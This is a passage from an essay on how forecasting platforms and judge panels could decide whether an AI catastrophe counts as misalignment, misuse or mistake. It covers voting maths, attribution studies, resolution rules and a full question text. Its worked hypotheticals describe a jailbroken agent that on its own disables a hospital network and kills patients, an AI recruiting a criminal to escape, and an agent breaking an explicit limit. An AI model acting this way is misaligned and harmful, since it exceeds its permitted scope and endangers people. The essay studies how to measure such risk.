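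The judges need to understand server logs and how AI agents work, and at least one should have experience weighing conflicting testimony. A question may stay open for fifteen years, and some judges named at the start will die, retire or join AI companies in that time. Naming all the judges after the event would let whoever appoints them choose people for their known opinions. It is better to keep a public list of willing judges and draw some at random once there is an event to judge.

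The hardest part of choosing judges is excluding conflicts of interest without excluding everyone who knows the subject. A rival developer's employees are as conflicted as those of the developer whose model is in question, since they gain if that model looks misaligned. Many independent experts have received research funding from AI companies or, like METR, access to their models. It seems best to exclude people with direct financial interests and make the others disclose their ties.

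Opinions are a different matter. A researcher who has warned for years that AI systems will turn on people might enjoy being proved right, and so might a sceptic who has mocked the idea. Excluding everyone with a published view would leave a panel of people who had never thought about the problem. But someone who has already said in public how this particular event should count would have to retract that to rule the other way, and should not sit. Suitable wording would be:

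> The appointing body will keep a public list of at least 15 people willing to judge this question. When an event might qualify, it will remove anyone with a conflict of interest and draw five judges and two substitutes at random. A person has a conflict if, in the past three years, they have worked for, been paid to advise or directly held shares in the developer, the operator, a victim or a competing developer. They also have a conflict if they have forecast or bet on this question or publicly classified the event. Judges must disclose any other funding or access from AI companies. Forecasters may object to a judge within 14 days, and the appointing body will publish its reply.

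### What a majority adds

A majority vote among several judges can be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose each of five judges has a 75% chance of classifying an event correctly, and their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.75<sup>3</sup> × 0.25<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.264, because there are ten ways to choose the three. The probability that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.75<sup>4</sup> × 0.25, or about 0.396, and the probability that all five are right is 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.237. Together, these give the majority about a 90% chance of being right. With three such judges the chance would be about 84%, and with nine it would be about 95%.

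By the same calculation, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge if each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time. Judges could do this badly when an event is disguised, such as an attack that a government ordered and then blamed on a malfunctioning AI agent.

The assumption that the judges' errors are independent is weak, because all the judges will read more or less the same reports. Suppose the public evidence points to the right answer in 80% of cases and misleads in the other 20%. Each judge is right 90% of the time when the evidence points to the right answer and 15% of the time when it misleads. Each judge is still right 75% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75).

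| Number of judges | Majority correct if errors are independent | Majority correct if the evidence misleads in a fifth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% |
| 9 | 95% | 80% |

In the last column, going from five judges to nine barely improves accuracy, and even a thousand judges would not exceed 80%. Five judges nearly always reach the answer that the evidence points to, even when the evidence is misleading and that answer is wrong. Anthropic's first account of its 2026 break-ins, which attributed them mainly to an operational failure, could have misled a panel this way. Five careful people who read it in August would probably all have accepted an explanation that the company partly withdrew a few weeks later.

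The money for four more judges would therefore be better spent on evidence, for instance on an engineer who can check whether the published logs support the developer's summary. The organiser can also ask the developer, the operator and the victim to comment on one another's accounts. The panel should treat official findings as evidence and still reach its own verdict.

Discussion adds another source of shared error because the first confident speaker may sway the others, so the judges should vote privately and in writing before they talk. Some judges will have overlooked something in their first vote, and a second vote after the discussion lets them correct that. Publishing both counts shows how much the discussion changed the vote. If a panel moves from 3–2 to 5–0, the judges' reasons should show whether a document persuaded the minority or whether they just gave in.

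### How the description of an event changes judgments

A panel's first votes depend on the file that someone writes for the judges. The closest evidence on how much the writing matters comes from experiments with laypeople. Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited nearly 700 people in the UK and US for the five studies in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Each participant read a short description of a hack that hit hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen them. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

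In the first study, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asked a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, participants rated the AI's causality at 80.4 and Brown's at 42.2. The second study compared three versions, including one in which Brown told the system to hack the bank. In that version, his average score was 82 and the AI's was 62.2. The table gives the average causality scores for these and some later versions. The scores need not add up to 100, because participants rated each party separately.

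| What participants read | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack (first study) | 42.2 | 80.4 | |
| The same, adding that the user wanted to fund a political campaign | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
| User orders the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer did too little testing | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
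| User orders the hacking, developer knew of the danger | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| User asks for money, a language model plans the hack and a separate tool does it | 25.0 | 68.7 (model), 78.4 (tool) | |

The participants gave the higher score to whichever party had chosen the hacking, so their intuitions roughly match a distinction based on who sought the harm. But they saw both parties as causes to some extent. In the first two studies, the AI scored above 60 even when it was following orders, and Brown scored above 40 even when he had asked for nothing illegal. A panel asked whether AI was "a cause" of the losses could reasonably answer yes in every version. The judges therefore need to know that they are deciding who sought the harm, not how much each party caused it.

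The AI's score was about the same whether it had developed its own desire for influence and wanted money to get it, or had merely chosen a criminal way to do what Brown had asked. Criteria that require an AI to pursue "its own goals" would separate two cases that these participants treated alike.

Adding a negligent developer lowered the causality score of the user, Brown, from 50.9 to 38.1 when he had set a harmless goal, but didn't lower it when he had ordered the hacking. The AI's score did not change significantly in either case. Carro and Lagnado infer that bringing in another human affects how people judge the humans already in the story, but not how they judge the AI. The comparison is imperfect because only the version without the developer mentioned Brown's political campaign. Brown scored only 42.2 in the first study, which also left out the campaign, so much of the fall might come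 from dropping it. But the version with the developer also said that Brown had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have raised his score if anything.

The last row of the table is more worrying for anyone who writes an evidence file. Brown did the same thing as before, but the account described the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. His score fell to 25, compared with 42.2 in the first study. An operator's lawyer could use this effect by describing the software in great detail and the operator in a single sentence.

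In another study, which reversed the roles, an AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did it himself. Participants rated him 84.4 for causality and the AI 56.3. In Shah and colleagues' example, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it escape, and people with the same intuitions might blame only the criminal. The criteria have to specify what the judges should do when an AI gives the orders.

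The scores are weak evidence of how an expert panel would vote. Carro and Lagnado asked participants to rate degrees of causality and blame, not to choose between misuse and misalignment, and told them what had happened as established fact. Real judges will disagree about the facts, and they will have written definitions and weeks to apply them. Their answers will probably also vary less than the participants' did. Brown's score in the first study had a standard deviation of 33 points, which means many answers were far from the average.

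The effect of the description may well carry over, since expertise in machine learning is no obvious protection against a slanted summary. The studies didn't test experts, so this is a guess, but precautions are cheap:

> Two people will prepare the evidence file independently and then combine their versions, noting any disagreement. The file will describe the AI system as one party, however many models and tools it contains, unless a difference between its parts affects the answer. It will state separately what each human asked for, what the system did, and the reasons given in each source for the system's actions.

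### Borrowing rules from people who classify incidents

Researchers who classify hundreds of incidents must decide close cases quickly and consistently, so their rules are a useful model for a panel's instructions. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) coded 9,001 AI incidents for *Whose Risks Count?* and compared 1,901 of them with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to investors. Their first rule for close calls, "Who drove it", puts an incident under malicious use if a person deliberately used AI to do harm, and under misinformation or system failure if the system failed or misbehaved on its own.

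A separate label records whether somebody used the system in a way that did not fit the purpose its provider presents it for. If so, the coder records whether the deployer, a user or a third party, such as a fraudster, misused it. The coder looks at the use that led to the harm and ignores whether the system worked properly, so a voice generator that works perfectly in a scam still counts as misused. Coders can choose "unclear" only if the material doesn't show how anyone used the system. They don't decide whether the misuse was foreseeable, which Allmendinger and colleagues consider a legal question.

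Another label records how much control people had over the system's act, from a person using the system as a tool to nobody being able to review or stop what it did. It makes sense to keep this label separate from misuse. The payment attack, for example, is misuse with very little human control, and a judge who could choose only one label might focus on the agent's autonomy and overlook the engineer's order.

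The rules work less well for separating misalignment from mistakes. One of the study's categories covers systems that act against their operators' or users' intent in pursuit of an objective. Another covers lack of capability or robustness, and the codebook gives an agent deleting files as an example. An agent might delete files by accident or because they were in its way, but none of the rules for close calls separates the two categories. The retailer's agent in the price search could therefore fall under either. A panel would need an additional rule, such as the one about whether the agent exceeded its scope.

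The rules on evidence are probably the most useful part for a panel. For every label, the coder must copy the shortest passage from the file that supports it and may not rely on outside knowledge. If nobody can find the passage in the file, the label is void. A panel could adopt most of this:

For each finding, a judge must cite the supporting passages in the shared evidence file. A judge who knows of other relevant evidence must add it to the file before relying on it. If nothing in the file supports a finding that a human asked for the harm, the judge must vote that no human did.

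### What agreement between coders shows

The coders in this study were two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5, which coded everything, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which coded a tenth of the incidents again. Allmendinger and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when most cases are of one kind. Suppose two judges each label 90% of incidents as misuse and agree on 95% of them. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is 0.13 / 0.18, or about 0.72. A panel organiser who reported only the 95% agreement would overstate how well the judges understood one another.

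The two models agreed closely on the type of risk, the label closest to the split between misuse and misalignment, with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90. On 100 incidents, Opus and a human coder reached 0.92 across all the labels. The models agreed least on the deployer, the organisation running the system, with kappa falling to 0.66 in one of three runs. People usually mean the deployer when they refer to an AI's "operator", so a question about an AI "acting against its operators" depends on the label with the weakest agreement.

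High agreement doesn't prove that the coders were right, because two models from one company may have learned the same mistakes. This is the problem of shared evidence again. The researchers also used a majority vote of three separate model runs to decide whether two records describe the same incident. That helps against random errors but not against a misunderstanding that recurs in every run. AI models could still help a panel find passages in a long file, but they should not vote, especially if their developer is one of the parties.

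Coders can also lack the evidence to classify an incident. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts incidents by how the harm came about. Three of its mechanisms are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse against the developer's intentions, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from putting a working system in the wrong setting. An incident can involve several mechanisms.

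Hoffmann tested the scheme on 200 random incidents from a public database. In 48 of them (24%), she could not tell whether somebody had misused an existing model or built one for the purpose, because outsiders usually can't see which model a system contains. A forecasting question can avoid most of this difficulty by excluding harm that any human sought, whether that person built the system or only used it. A panel using that definition could easily classify most of the 48 cases, though they are hard for a policymaker who wants to know whom to regulate.

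Hoffmann's scheme has no separate category for misalignment. The nearest is AI failure, which covers errors, malfunctions and bias, and accounts for 89 of the 200 incidents. A panel that used her categories would still have to separate misaligned systems from merely defective ones.

Hoffmann treats a harm as unintentional unless there is evidence that developers or deployers intended it rather than just failed to consider it. This default is worth copying, and it agrees with the earlier suggestion to exclude an event as human-ordered only if there is evidence that a human gave the order.

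### Counting the votes

Even when all five judges have voted, the result can depend on how somebody adds up the votes. The criteria suggested earlier have two parts: an AI agent must have done the harm outside its scope, and the event is excluded if a human asked for the harm. Suppose the judges vote like this:

| Judge | Did an agent do it outside its scope? | Did a human ask for the harm? | Judge's own answer |
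|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | NO |
| B | Yes | Yes | NO |
| C | Yes | No | YES |
| D | No | No | NO |
| E | No | No | NO |
| Majority | Yes | No | NO |

If the panel votes on each part, three of the five judges find that an agent exceeded its scope and three find that no human asked for the harm, so the question resolves YES. If the panel votes only on the final answer, the question resolves NO by four to one. Both procedures are fair, but a forecaster needs to know beforehand which one applies.

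Voting on each part seems better, although the result in the table will look absurd to some people. Readers can compare each finding with the evidence, and a judge can't vote NO for a reason outside the criteria. Errors are also easier to correct. If a message later proves that a human gave the order, everyone can see which finding was wrong.

A simple majority suits a standard of "more likely than not". A stricter rule would make a YES more reliable but would miss too many events for a question meant to measure risk. Suppose five independent judges vote once on the final answer, and each is right 75% of the time. Requiring four YES votes instead of three cuts the chance of wrongly counting an event from about 10% to under 2%, but raises the chance of missing an event that should count from about 10% to 37%.

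The panel should publish reasons, including those of any judge who disagreed. Doing so takes time and may expose judges to angry companies or lawsuits. Publishing the reasons without attaching names to individual votes gives them some protection, while the public list still lets people check for conflicts. Suitable wording would be:

The judges will first vote privately and in writing on two questions: whether an AI agent more likely than not caused the harm while acting outside its scope, and whether a human more likely than not asked for the harm. They will then discuss the evidence and vote again. A majority of the five judges will decide each finding in the second vote, and the forecasting question's criteria will determine its answer from those two findings. The panel will publish both sets of vote counts and the reasons for each finding, including dissents, but not how each judge voted.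 A substitute will replace any judge who does not vote.

### Forecasting the panel

When any judges resolve a question, forecasters have to predict the probability that the judges will say YES. This differs most from the probability of the event when true cases are rare compared with cases that resemble them. Suppose there is a 12% chance of a large enough AI catastrophe before the question closes, made up of 3% for one that meets the definition and 9% for one that doesn't. If a panel classifies 90% of cases correctly, the probability of YES is 0.03 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.1, or 3.6%. That is close to the true 3%, but a quarter of the YES answers would be wrong. With a single judge who is right 75% of the time, the probability of YES rises to 4.5%, and half of the YES answers would be wrong.

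Forecasters who know who the judges are will also try to guess their opinions. Keeping the judges anonymous would prevent this, but then nobody could check them for conflicts of interest. Drawing them at random from a public list is a compromise, because forecasters can see the candidates without knowing which ones will be chosen. The platform should also stop accepting forecasts once it has named the five judges, or the last forecasts will mostly reflect guesses about how those judges think.

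The best way to make a panel predictable is to test it before the question opens. The people on the list could rule separately on a few invented events, such as the payment attack, the price search and the gas failure, and the platform could publish their answers. If fourteen of fifteen agree about the payment attack but split eight to seven on the gas failure, the question writer knows which part of the criteria to rewrite. Half of the judges could read versions of the events that divide the AI into a model and a tool. If their answers differ much from the others', the judges are as sensitive to the description as Carro and Lagnado's participants were, and the organiser has time to fix the instructions.

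## Undecided cases, and a full question text worked through

A careful panel can still reach its deadline without an answer. Evidence may be missing, for instance because the operator destroyed the machine that held the agent's instructions. In other cases the judges know everything that happened but can't choose between misuse and misalignment, because a human ordered part of the harm and the agent added the rest. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can tell what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't say how to treat them. Both are forms of annulment, since the question resolves as neither YES nor NO and Metaculus scores no forecasts on it.

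A question writer can deal with mixed events in advance by saying how to divide the harm between misalignment and misuse. The writer also has to choose how the question resolves if the evidence is missing, and that choice changes the right forecast from the day the question opens.

### A formula for the effect of the resolution rule

Suppose a question asks whether misalignment will cause a catastrophe, and every qualifying event is either misalignment or misuse. Five numbers determine the forecast:

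- *h* is the chance that a qualifying harm happens.
- *m* is the share of such harms that are misalignment.
- *d* is the chance that somebody rules on the category in time.
- *s* is the chance that a ruling recognises misalignment as misalignment.
- *f* is the chance that a ruling wrongly classes misuse as misalignment.

If an undecided event counts as NO, then:

P(YES) = h × d × [m × s + (1 − m) × f]

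The bracketed term is the share of rulings that name misalignment, rightly or wrongly. With the invented values h = 0.20, m = 0.4, d = 0.6, s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, that term is 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38, and P(YES) is 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.38, or about 4.6%. The true probability of a misalignment catastrophe is h × m, or 8%, but a forecaster who knew all five numbers should still answer 4.6%.

Most of the gap comes from late rulings. If every ruling arrived in time, the forecast would be 7.6%. The judges' errors nearly cancel because they miss a fifth of the misalignment cases but wrongly count a tenth of the misuse cases, which are more common, as misalignment. The errors no longer cancel when misalignment is rare. If m is 0.05, the true probability is 1% and the formula gives 1.6%. With the other values unchanged, counting undecided events as NO understates the risk only if misalignment makes up more than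 about a tenth of the harms.

A reader who sees a forecast of about 5% therefore can't tell what the forecaster believes about misalignment. She may think that 40% of AI catastrophes would be misalignment but that investigators would often rule too late, or that only 20% would be and every ruling would arrive in time, which gives 4.8%. The first belief gives more reason to worry about AI systems, but the two forecasts are almost the same.

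Scores won't show which forecasters allowed for the rule, because ignoring it changes a score so little. The crowd-forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, which sums the squared errors across the possible answers. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, it runs from 0 (best) to 2. A forecaster who ignores the rule and answers 8% instead of 4.6% does worse by an average of 2 × (0.080 − 0.046)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.002 points. Some forecasters will adjust for the rule and others won't, so the published median will reflect both kinds of forecast.

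### Five treatments of an undecided event

Counting undecided events as NO is simple and lets the question close on time. Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on future events, does this in some contracts. One contract, on the level of an index, resolves the affected outcomes to No if the data are missing or incomplete when it expires. This is harmless when the gap in the data is unrelated to the index's level. But after an AI catastrophe, the developer may hold the missing records, and if it doesn't want its model classed as misaligned, it could get a NO by withholding them.

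Annulling undecided cases raises the forecast only slightly, from the earlier 4.56% to about 5.0%. Only resolved questions count, so we divide 4.56% by the chance that the question resolves at all, which is 1 − 0.20 × 0.4, or 0.92. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a Manifold user called dreev writes that annulment (N/A on Manifold) may be the least unfair result if the ambiguity was no more likely to arise one way than the other. Here it is much more likely one way, because nobody disputes a NO when there is no catastrophe. Every annulment therefore removes a case in which the harm happened.

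Annulment can also be abused. In dreev's example, someone creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and puts all his money on YES. If they don't come, he starts a debate about what "aliens" meant and offers everyone their money back. Another user describes a trader who spots an ambiguity, bets on whichever side pays more, and plans to demand N/A if the ruling goes against him. A market about "misaligned AI" would be open to both tactics, because the term is easy to dispute. Annulment also hurts honest traders, because N/A on Manifold reverses every trade, including those of people who had already sold at a profit.

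Extending the deadline is the only treatment that can bring in more evidence. If an extension raises d from 0.6 to 0.9, the forecast rises to 6.8%. Many platforms allow extensions. Kalshi can move a contract's expiration date if delayed data would prevent an accurate result. Some markets on Polymarket have a data availability clause, which delays resolution until the necessary information exists (Polymarket Guide, *Additional Clauses*). GJ Open pushes back an end date only if the question doesn't specify one.

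Without such a clause, these markets settle much too quickly for an AI catastrophe. Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee has 24 hours to decide a disputed outcome. On Polymarket, a disputed resolution takes four to six days, including a debate of 24 to 48 hours before holders of a crypto token vote. Anthropic took 41 days to publish the first revision of its account of the 2026 break-ins. But waiting longer doesn't help if the evidence no longer exists.

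A fourth treatment is to resolve the question to a percentage between NO and YES. When a trader suggested this for Oleg Eterevsky's Manifold market on AI-caused losses, Eterevsky said he might resolve an unclear case to 50%, but anything finer seemed too subjective. A panel can provide a finer number by voting. For example, a three-to-two vote for misalignment resolves the question to 60%. If the votes in undecided cases favour misalignment as often as timely rulings do, the forecast is 7.6%.

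Resolving every undecided case to 50% instead gives 8.6%, which is close to the true 8% only by luck. With m at 0.05, the same rule gives 5.6% when the truth is 1%. Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3* says that Polymarket's 50-50 outcome is for cases that lack verifiable information, not for compromising between two sides.

Kalshi sometimes pays out at the last traded price, as it did in February 2026 for a market on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform during the Super Bowl halftime show. She danced on stage and mouthed some of the words, but nobody could tell whether she was singing. Kalshi paid 26 cents per contract to YES holders and 74 cents to NO holders. One trader complained to the federal regulator that he had received $1,300 instead of $5,000, according to CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026). Polymarket paid YES in full because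 its rules counted her live presence as a performance, while Kalshi's excluded appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument (Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* compares the two). Anyone who had bet on YES at one exchange and NO at the other to lock in a profit could have lost money. Shepstone (2026) calls this risk settlement divergence in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*.

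Resolving a question to the share of panel votes is better than resolving it to the last market price, because judges have read the evidence, while traders are partly guessing how the market will settle. But a result of 60% could mean either that the judges were unsure whether a human ordered the attack or that they were sure he ordered about half of it. On a panel of five, each vote also moves the result by 20 percentage points, so the companies have a reason to lobby even a judge who can't change the majority. Some platforms can't use this method at all. On Metaculus, for example, a yes/no question has to resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled.

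The last treatment is to add an answer for cases that are mixed or undetermined. Metaculus has a format for questions where exactly one of several answers will be correct and the probabilities must add up to 100%, which it announced in *Metaculus introduces multiple choice questions*. With the invented values, a forecaster would give 80% to no catastrophe, 4.6% to misalignment, 7.4% to misuse and 8% to undetermined. The figure for misalignment is as low as under the first treatment, but readers can see that another 8% covers catastrophes with a mixed or undetermined cause. However, judges may choose "undetermined" to avoid a dispute.

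| Treatment of undecided events | Calculation | Forecast for misalignment (true value 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as NO | 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.38 | 4.6% |
| Annul the question | 0.0456 / 0.92 | 5.0% |
| Extend the deadline until d is 0.9 | 0.20 × 0.9 × 0.38 | 6.8% |
| Resolve to the share of panel votes | 0.0456 + 0.08 × 0.38 | 7.6% |
| Add "mixed or undetermined" | 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.38 | 4.6%, with 8% undetermined |

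### Asking two questions instead of one

Stanford (2025) set a claim for a group forecasting exercise that has two conditions: an autonomous AI causes more than $1 billion in harm before 2030, and its actions did not result from deliberate human guidance. A group that gives this claim a 20% probability might doubt that the harm will happen or doubt that the AI will cause it without such guidance. To show which, the claim could be split into one question about whether the harm will happen and another about which category it will fall into if it does.

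With the invented values, the first question gets 20%. The second gets 38% if the platform annuls it whenever there is no harm or no ruling. Multiplying the two gives 7.6%. The pair loses less information than a single question because the first question can resolve correctly even if the second never does, so a late ruling can't turn a real catastrophe into a NO.

This works less well if one category takes longer to establish. Suppose rulings arrive in time for 40% of misalignment cases and 73% of misuse cases, still 60% overall. The pair then gives 5.7%. A single question that counts undecided events as NO gives 3.4%, so the pair is still better, but it has the problem dreev describes. Giving the second question a "mixed or undetermined" answer, instead of annulling it for lack of a ruling, lets readers see how many cases are likely to stay open and make their own guess about what those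 cases were.

Subtracting one forecast from another is a poor way to estimate the risk of misuse. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* subtracts Metaculus's forecast for a very large AI disaster from its forecast for a smaller one to estimate the chance of something in between. That is reasonable, since every very large disaster also meets the lower threshold. Using the same method for misuse would mean subtracting 4.6% from 20%, which gives 15.4%, when the true figure is 12%. Most of the difference comes from undecided cases of misalignment.

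Metaculus supports such pairs and annuls whichever branch doesn't occur, though both questions in a pair have to be YES/NO questions. Question 1495, on whether AI will be the cause if there is a global catastrophe, is the second question of such a pair. An older copy of Metaculus shows 37% for it and 30% for such a catastrophe by 2100, which together imply about an 11% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by then. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* points out that more than one catastrophe could occur by 2100, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. The second question in a pair should therefore specify which event it means, and the first event to become public is a convenient choice.

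Pairs have a drawback too. With these values, four out of five pairs would end without a catastrophe, leaving the second question unscored, so forecasters have little reason to spend time on it. Yet most of what anyone can learn about misalignment from a pair comes from that second question.

### A complete question text

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitely how it resolves. One example they give of a question that does not clearly pass is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" They suggest replacing it with several specific questions. The question text below does this by asking about deaths, requests and permissions.

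> Part 1: Will an AI agent cause at least 50 deaths in one event between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030?
>
> Part 2: If so, which category will the first such event to become public fall into: misalignment, misuse, mistake, or mixed or undetermined?
>
> 1. An AI agent is a system that chooses its own steps in carrying out a task. It causes a death if the person would probably have lived without something the agent did. A human's act counts as the agent's only if the agent recruited that human without anyone asking it to. All deaths from one run, or from agents working together, belong to one event. Dates are in Coordinated Universal Time.
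>
> 2. A user is anyone who gave the agent a task or standing instructions, whether or not they had the right to. This includes anyone who jailbroke the system, stole it or planted instructions that it followed.
>
> 3. The category is misuse if a human asked for deaths, or for something that required them, in a prompt, configuration file, message or other material the agent read. Anyone who learned that the agent was causing deaths and could have stopped it, but let it continue because they wanted the results, counts as having asked for all later deaths.
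>
> 4. The category is misalignment if no human asked for the deaths and no user had permitted the act that caused them. An instruction permits whatever its words reasonably cover, except harmful means that the task did not need. An act that the instructions neither permit nor forbid counts as not permitted if the agent used access that the affected system's owner had not granted, deceived or threatened people who had not agreed to take part, or needlessly shut down something a user relied on.
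>
> 5. The category is mistake if no human asked for the deaths but a user had permitted the act that caused them.
>
> 6. The category is mixed or undetermined if none of the other three accounts for at least 50 deaths, more than one of them does, or the judges cannot tell.
>
> 7. Negligence, known risks, the developer's policies, missing or defeated safeguards, and the agent's motives or beliefs do not change the category. A false account that the agent gave a user, without a human telling it to, is evidence that the user had not permitted the act, but only if it helped the harm happen or continue.
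>
> 8. The judges will take facts, but not labels, from these sources, in order of preference: (a) a court, regulator or government inquiry that examined the logs or instructions; (b) an outside reviewer that examined them and could publish its conclusions without the company's approval; (c) the developer or operator; (d) news reports.
>
> 9. The platform will draw five judges without conflicts of interest from a public list. They will decide whether an agent caused the deaths, whether a human asked for them and whether a user had permitted the act, using the standard "more likely than not". If nothing in the evidence file shows a request, a judge must vote that there was none. If the file does not show what the users permitted, a judge must vote "cannot tell". The judges will vote in private, discuss the evidence and vote again. Each finding needs three votes. The panel will publish its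 vote counts and reasons.
>
> 10. The judges will decide six months after the event becomes public, or up to twelve months after if an inquiry or outside review is still under way. Part 1 resolves NO if no such event has become public by 31 December 2031, or if the judges find that none qualifies. The platform will annul Part 2 if Part 1 resolves NO, and for no other reason.

The question text names the user as the party, so ordinary jailbreaks don't count as misalignment. It includes the tests about orders and scope, with concealment only as supporting evidence. It omits reruns because the category doesn't depend on why the agent acted.

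Part 1 requires an agent to do the harm itself, so it excludes cases where a model helps a terrorist design a pathogen. A writer who wants to measure all deaths from AI can widen Part 1, and nearly every event this adds will be misuse.

On Metaculus, this text would need special permission. Under its guidelines, Metaculus rejects questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough. Staff normally resolve the questions, but Metaculus can give a question to a Resolution Council if it thinks the question could be among the top 1% in impact.

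### An extortionist, a laundry and a hospital

GJ Open generally doesn't say in advance how it would score a hypothetical event. That gives it more flexibility, but considering hypothetical events is the easiest way to find out what a question's text means.

Suppose that in March 2029 a man jailbreaks a hosted agent and tells it to lock every file on a laundry company's servers, demand $3 million and "keep the pressure on until they pay". The agent locks the files. The company has a login to a hospital group's computer system, which it uses to see how much linen each ward needs. On the second night, with no money paid, the agent uses this login to enter and disable the hospital group's network. It tells the company that the network will come back when the company pays.

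The extortionist is asleep. In the morning, after 52 patients have died, he reads the agent's report about the hospital. He replies "good, now they'll pay" and leaves the agent running. Eight more patients die before hospital staff restore the network. Police seize his laptop, which contains the whole exchange, and the vendor hands over its logs. A government inquiry finds that all 60 patients would probably have lived if the network had stayed up.

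Part 1 resolves YES based on the inquiry's finding. Hospital patients die every night even without an outage, so if the inquiry hadn't made this finding, the judges would have had to estimate how many of the deaths the outage caused.

For Part 2, the judges first identify the user. The extortionist gave the agent its task, so he is the user, although the vendor forbids extortion and he had no right to instruct the agent in this way. The jailbreak has no further effect on the category. The judges then separate the harm he ordered from the harm the agent added:

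| Harm | Deaths | Did a human ask for deaths? | Had the user permitted the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laundry's files are locked | 0 | No | Yes |
| The hospital network goes down, before he knows | 52 | No | No |
| The network stays down, after he knows | 8 | Yes | Yes |

The judges argue mainly about the second row. The instruction to keep the pressure on could cover angry emails, a higher ransom or a threat to delete the laundry's files. It's less clear whether it covers an attack on a hospital. In the first private vote, three judges find that he didn't ask for something that required the deaths. Two find that he did, because he told the agent not to stop and the laundry wasn't paying.

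An engineer on the panel points to an email in which the laundry's directors asked the agent for one more day to raise the money. The agent could have carried out its task by waiting, so the task did not require the deaths. One of the two judges changes her mind, and the panel finds in its second vote, four to one, that no human asked for the 52 deaths. It also finds, by the same margin, that the user had not permitted the attack on the hospital. The dissenting judge writes that someone who orders extortion without setting any limit has permitted any method that works.

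The vote is five to none that the extortionist asked for the last eight deaths, because he knew what was happening and welcomed it. Misalignment accounts for 52 deaths and misuse for eight. Only misalignment reaches 50, so Part 2 resolves to "misalignment".

Forecasters worried about misalignment want to know when an agent kills people in a way that the only person instructing it neither asked for nor permitted, as this agent did when it killed 52 people. A rule that put everything a criminal started under misuse would hide such cases. Many people will dislike this result because a criminal started the attack, but the category doesn't excuse him, and a court might well hold him responsible for all 60 deaths.

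The freight case has the same answer and needs less argument. The employee told the agent to touch nothing except the booking system, so cutting the site's power broke an explicit limit. The dissenting judge in the hospital case could agree with this answer, since she had objected that the extortionist set no limit.

If the extortionist had used an open-weight model on his own computer and wiped it, the judges would have no instructions to read. They would have to vote that they can't tell what he had permitted, and Part 2 would resolve to "mixed or undetermined". A single question on misalignment that counted undecided events as NO would resolve the same way as if there had been no catastrophe, despite the 60 deaths.

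### One-word changes that would reverse the result

Small edits to the text would change the answer, even with the same facts and judges.

| Wording | Changed to | Result for Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human asked for *deaths*" | "harm" | Misuse |
| "something that *required* them" | "risked" | Probably misuse |
| "permitted the *act* that caused them" | "attack" | Probably mistake |
| "at least *50* deaths", throughout | "60" | Mixed or undetermined |
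| "no *user* had permitted" | "developer" | Misalignment, as before |

Changing "deaths" to "harm" is the easiest mistake to make, because it seems like only a change of style. The extortionist asked for harm when he told the agent to lock the files, so the whole event would then count as misuse. If the wording were "risked", the judges would have to decide how dangerous it is to paralyse a company that supplies hospitals with clean linen, and most would probably find at least some risk to patients.

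Changing "act" to "attack" gives the strangest result. He permitted an attack, so if the judges treat everything the agent did as one attack, he permitted all of it. Because he hadn't asked for the first 52 deaths, they would then count as a mistake, even though the agent disabled the hospital on purpose.

Replacing "user" with "developer" makes no difference here because the agent acted against the wishes of both. It would matter if someone stole the model and told it to run a factory, and it misread a gauge and caused an explosion. The thief had permitted it to run the factory but the developer had not, so an ordinary mistake would count as misalignment under the "developer" wording.

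The threshold makes the result just as sensitive to the facts. If the extortionist had read his messages after the 49th death instead of the 52nd, neither category would have reached 50 and the answer would have been "mixed or undetermined". A question writer who finds this too arbitrary can assign the event to whichever category accounts for most of the deaths. The answer would then still be "misalignment" even if the extortionist had read his messages after the 31st death, but it would not show that he had chosen to let the other 29 people die.
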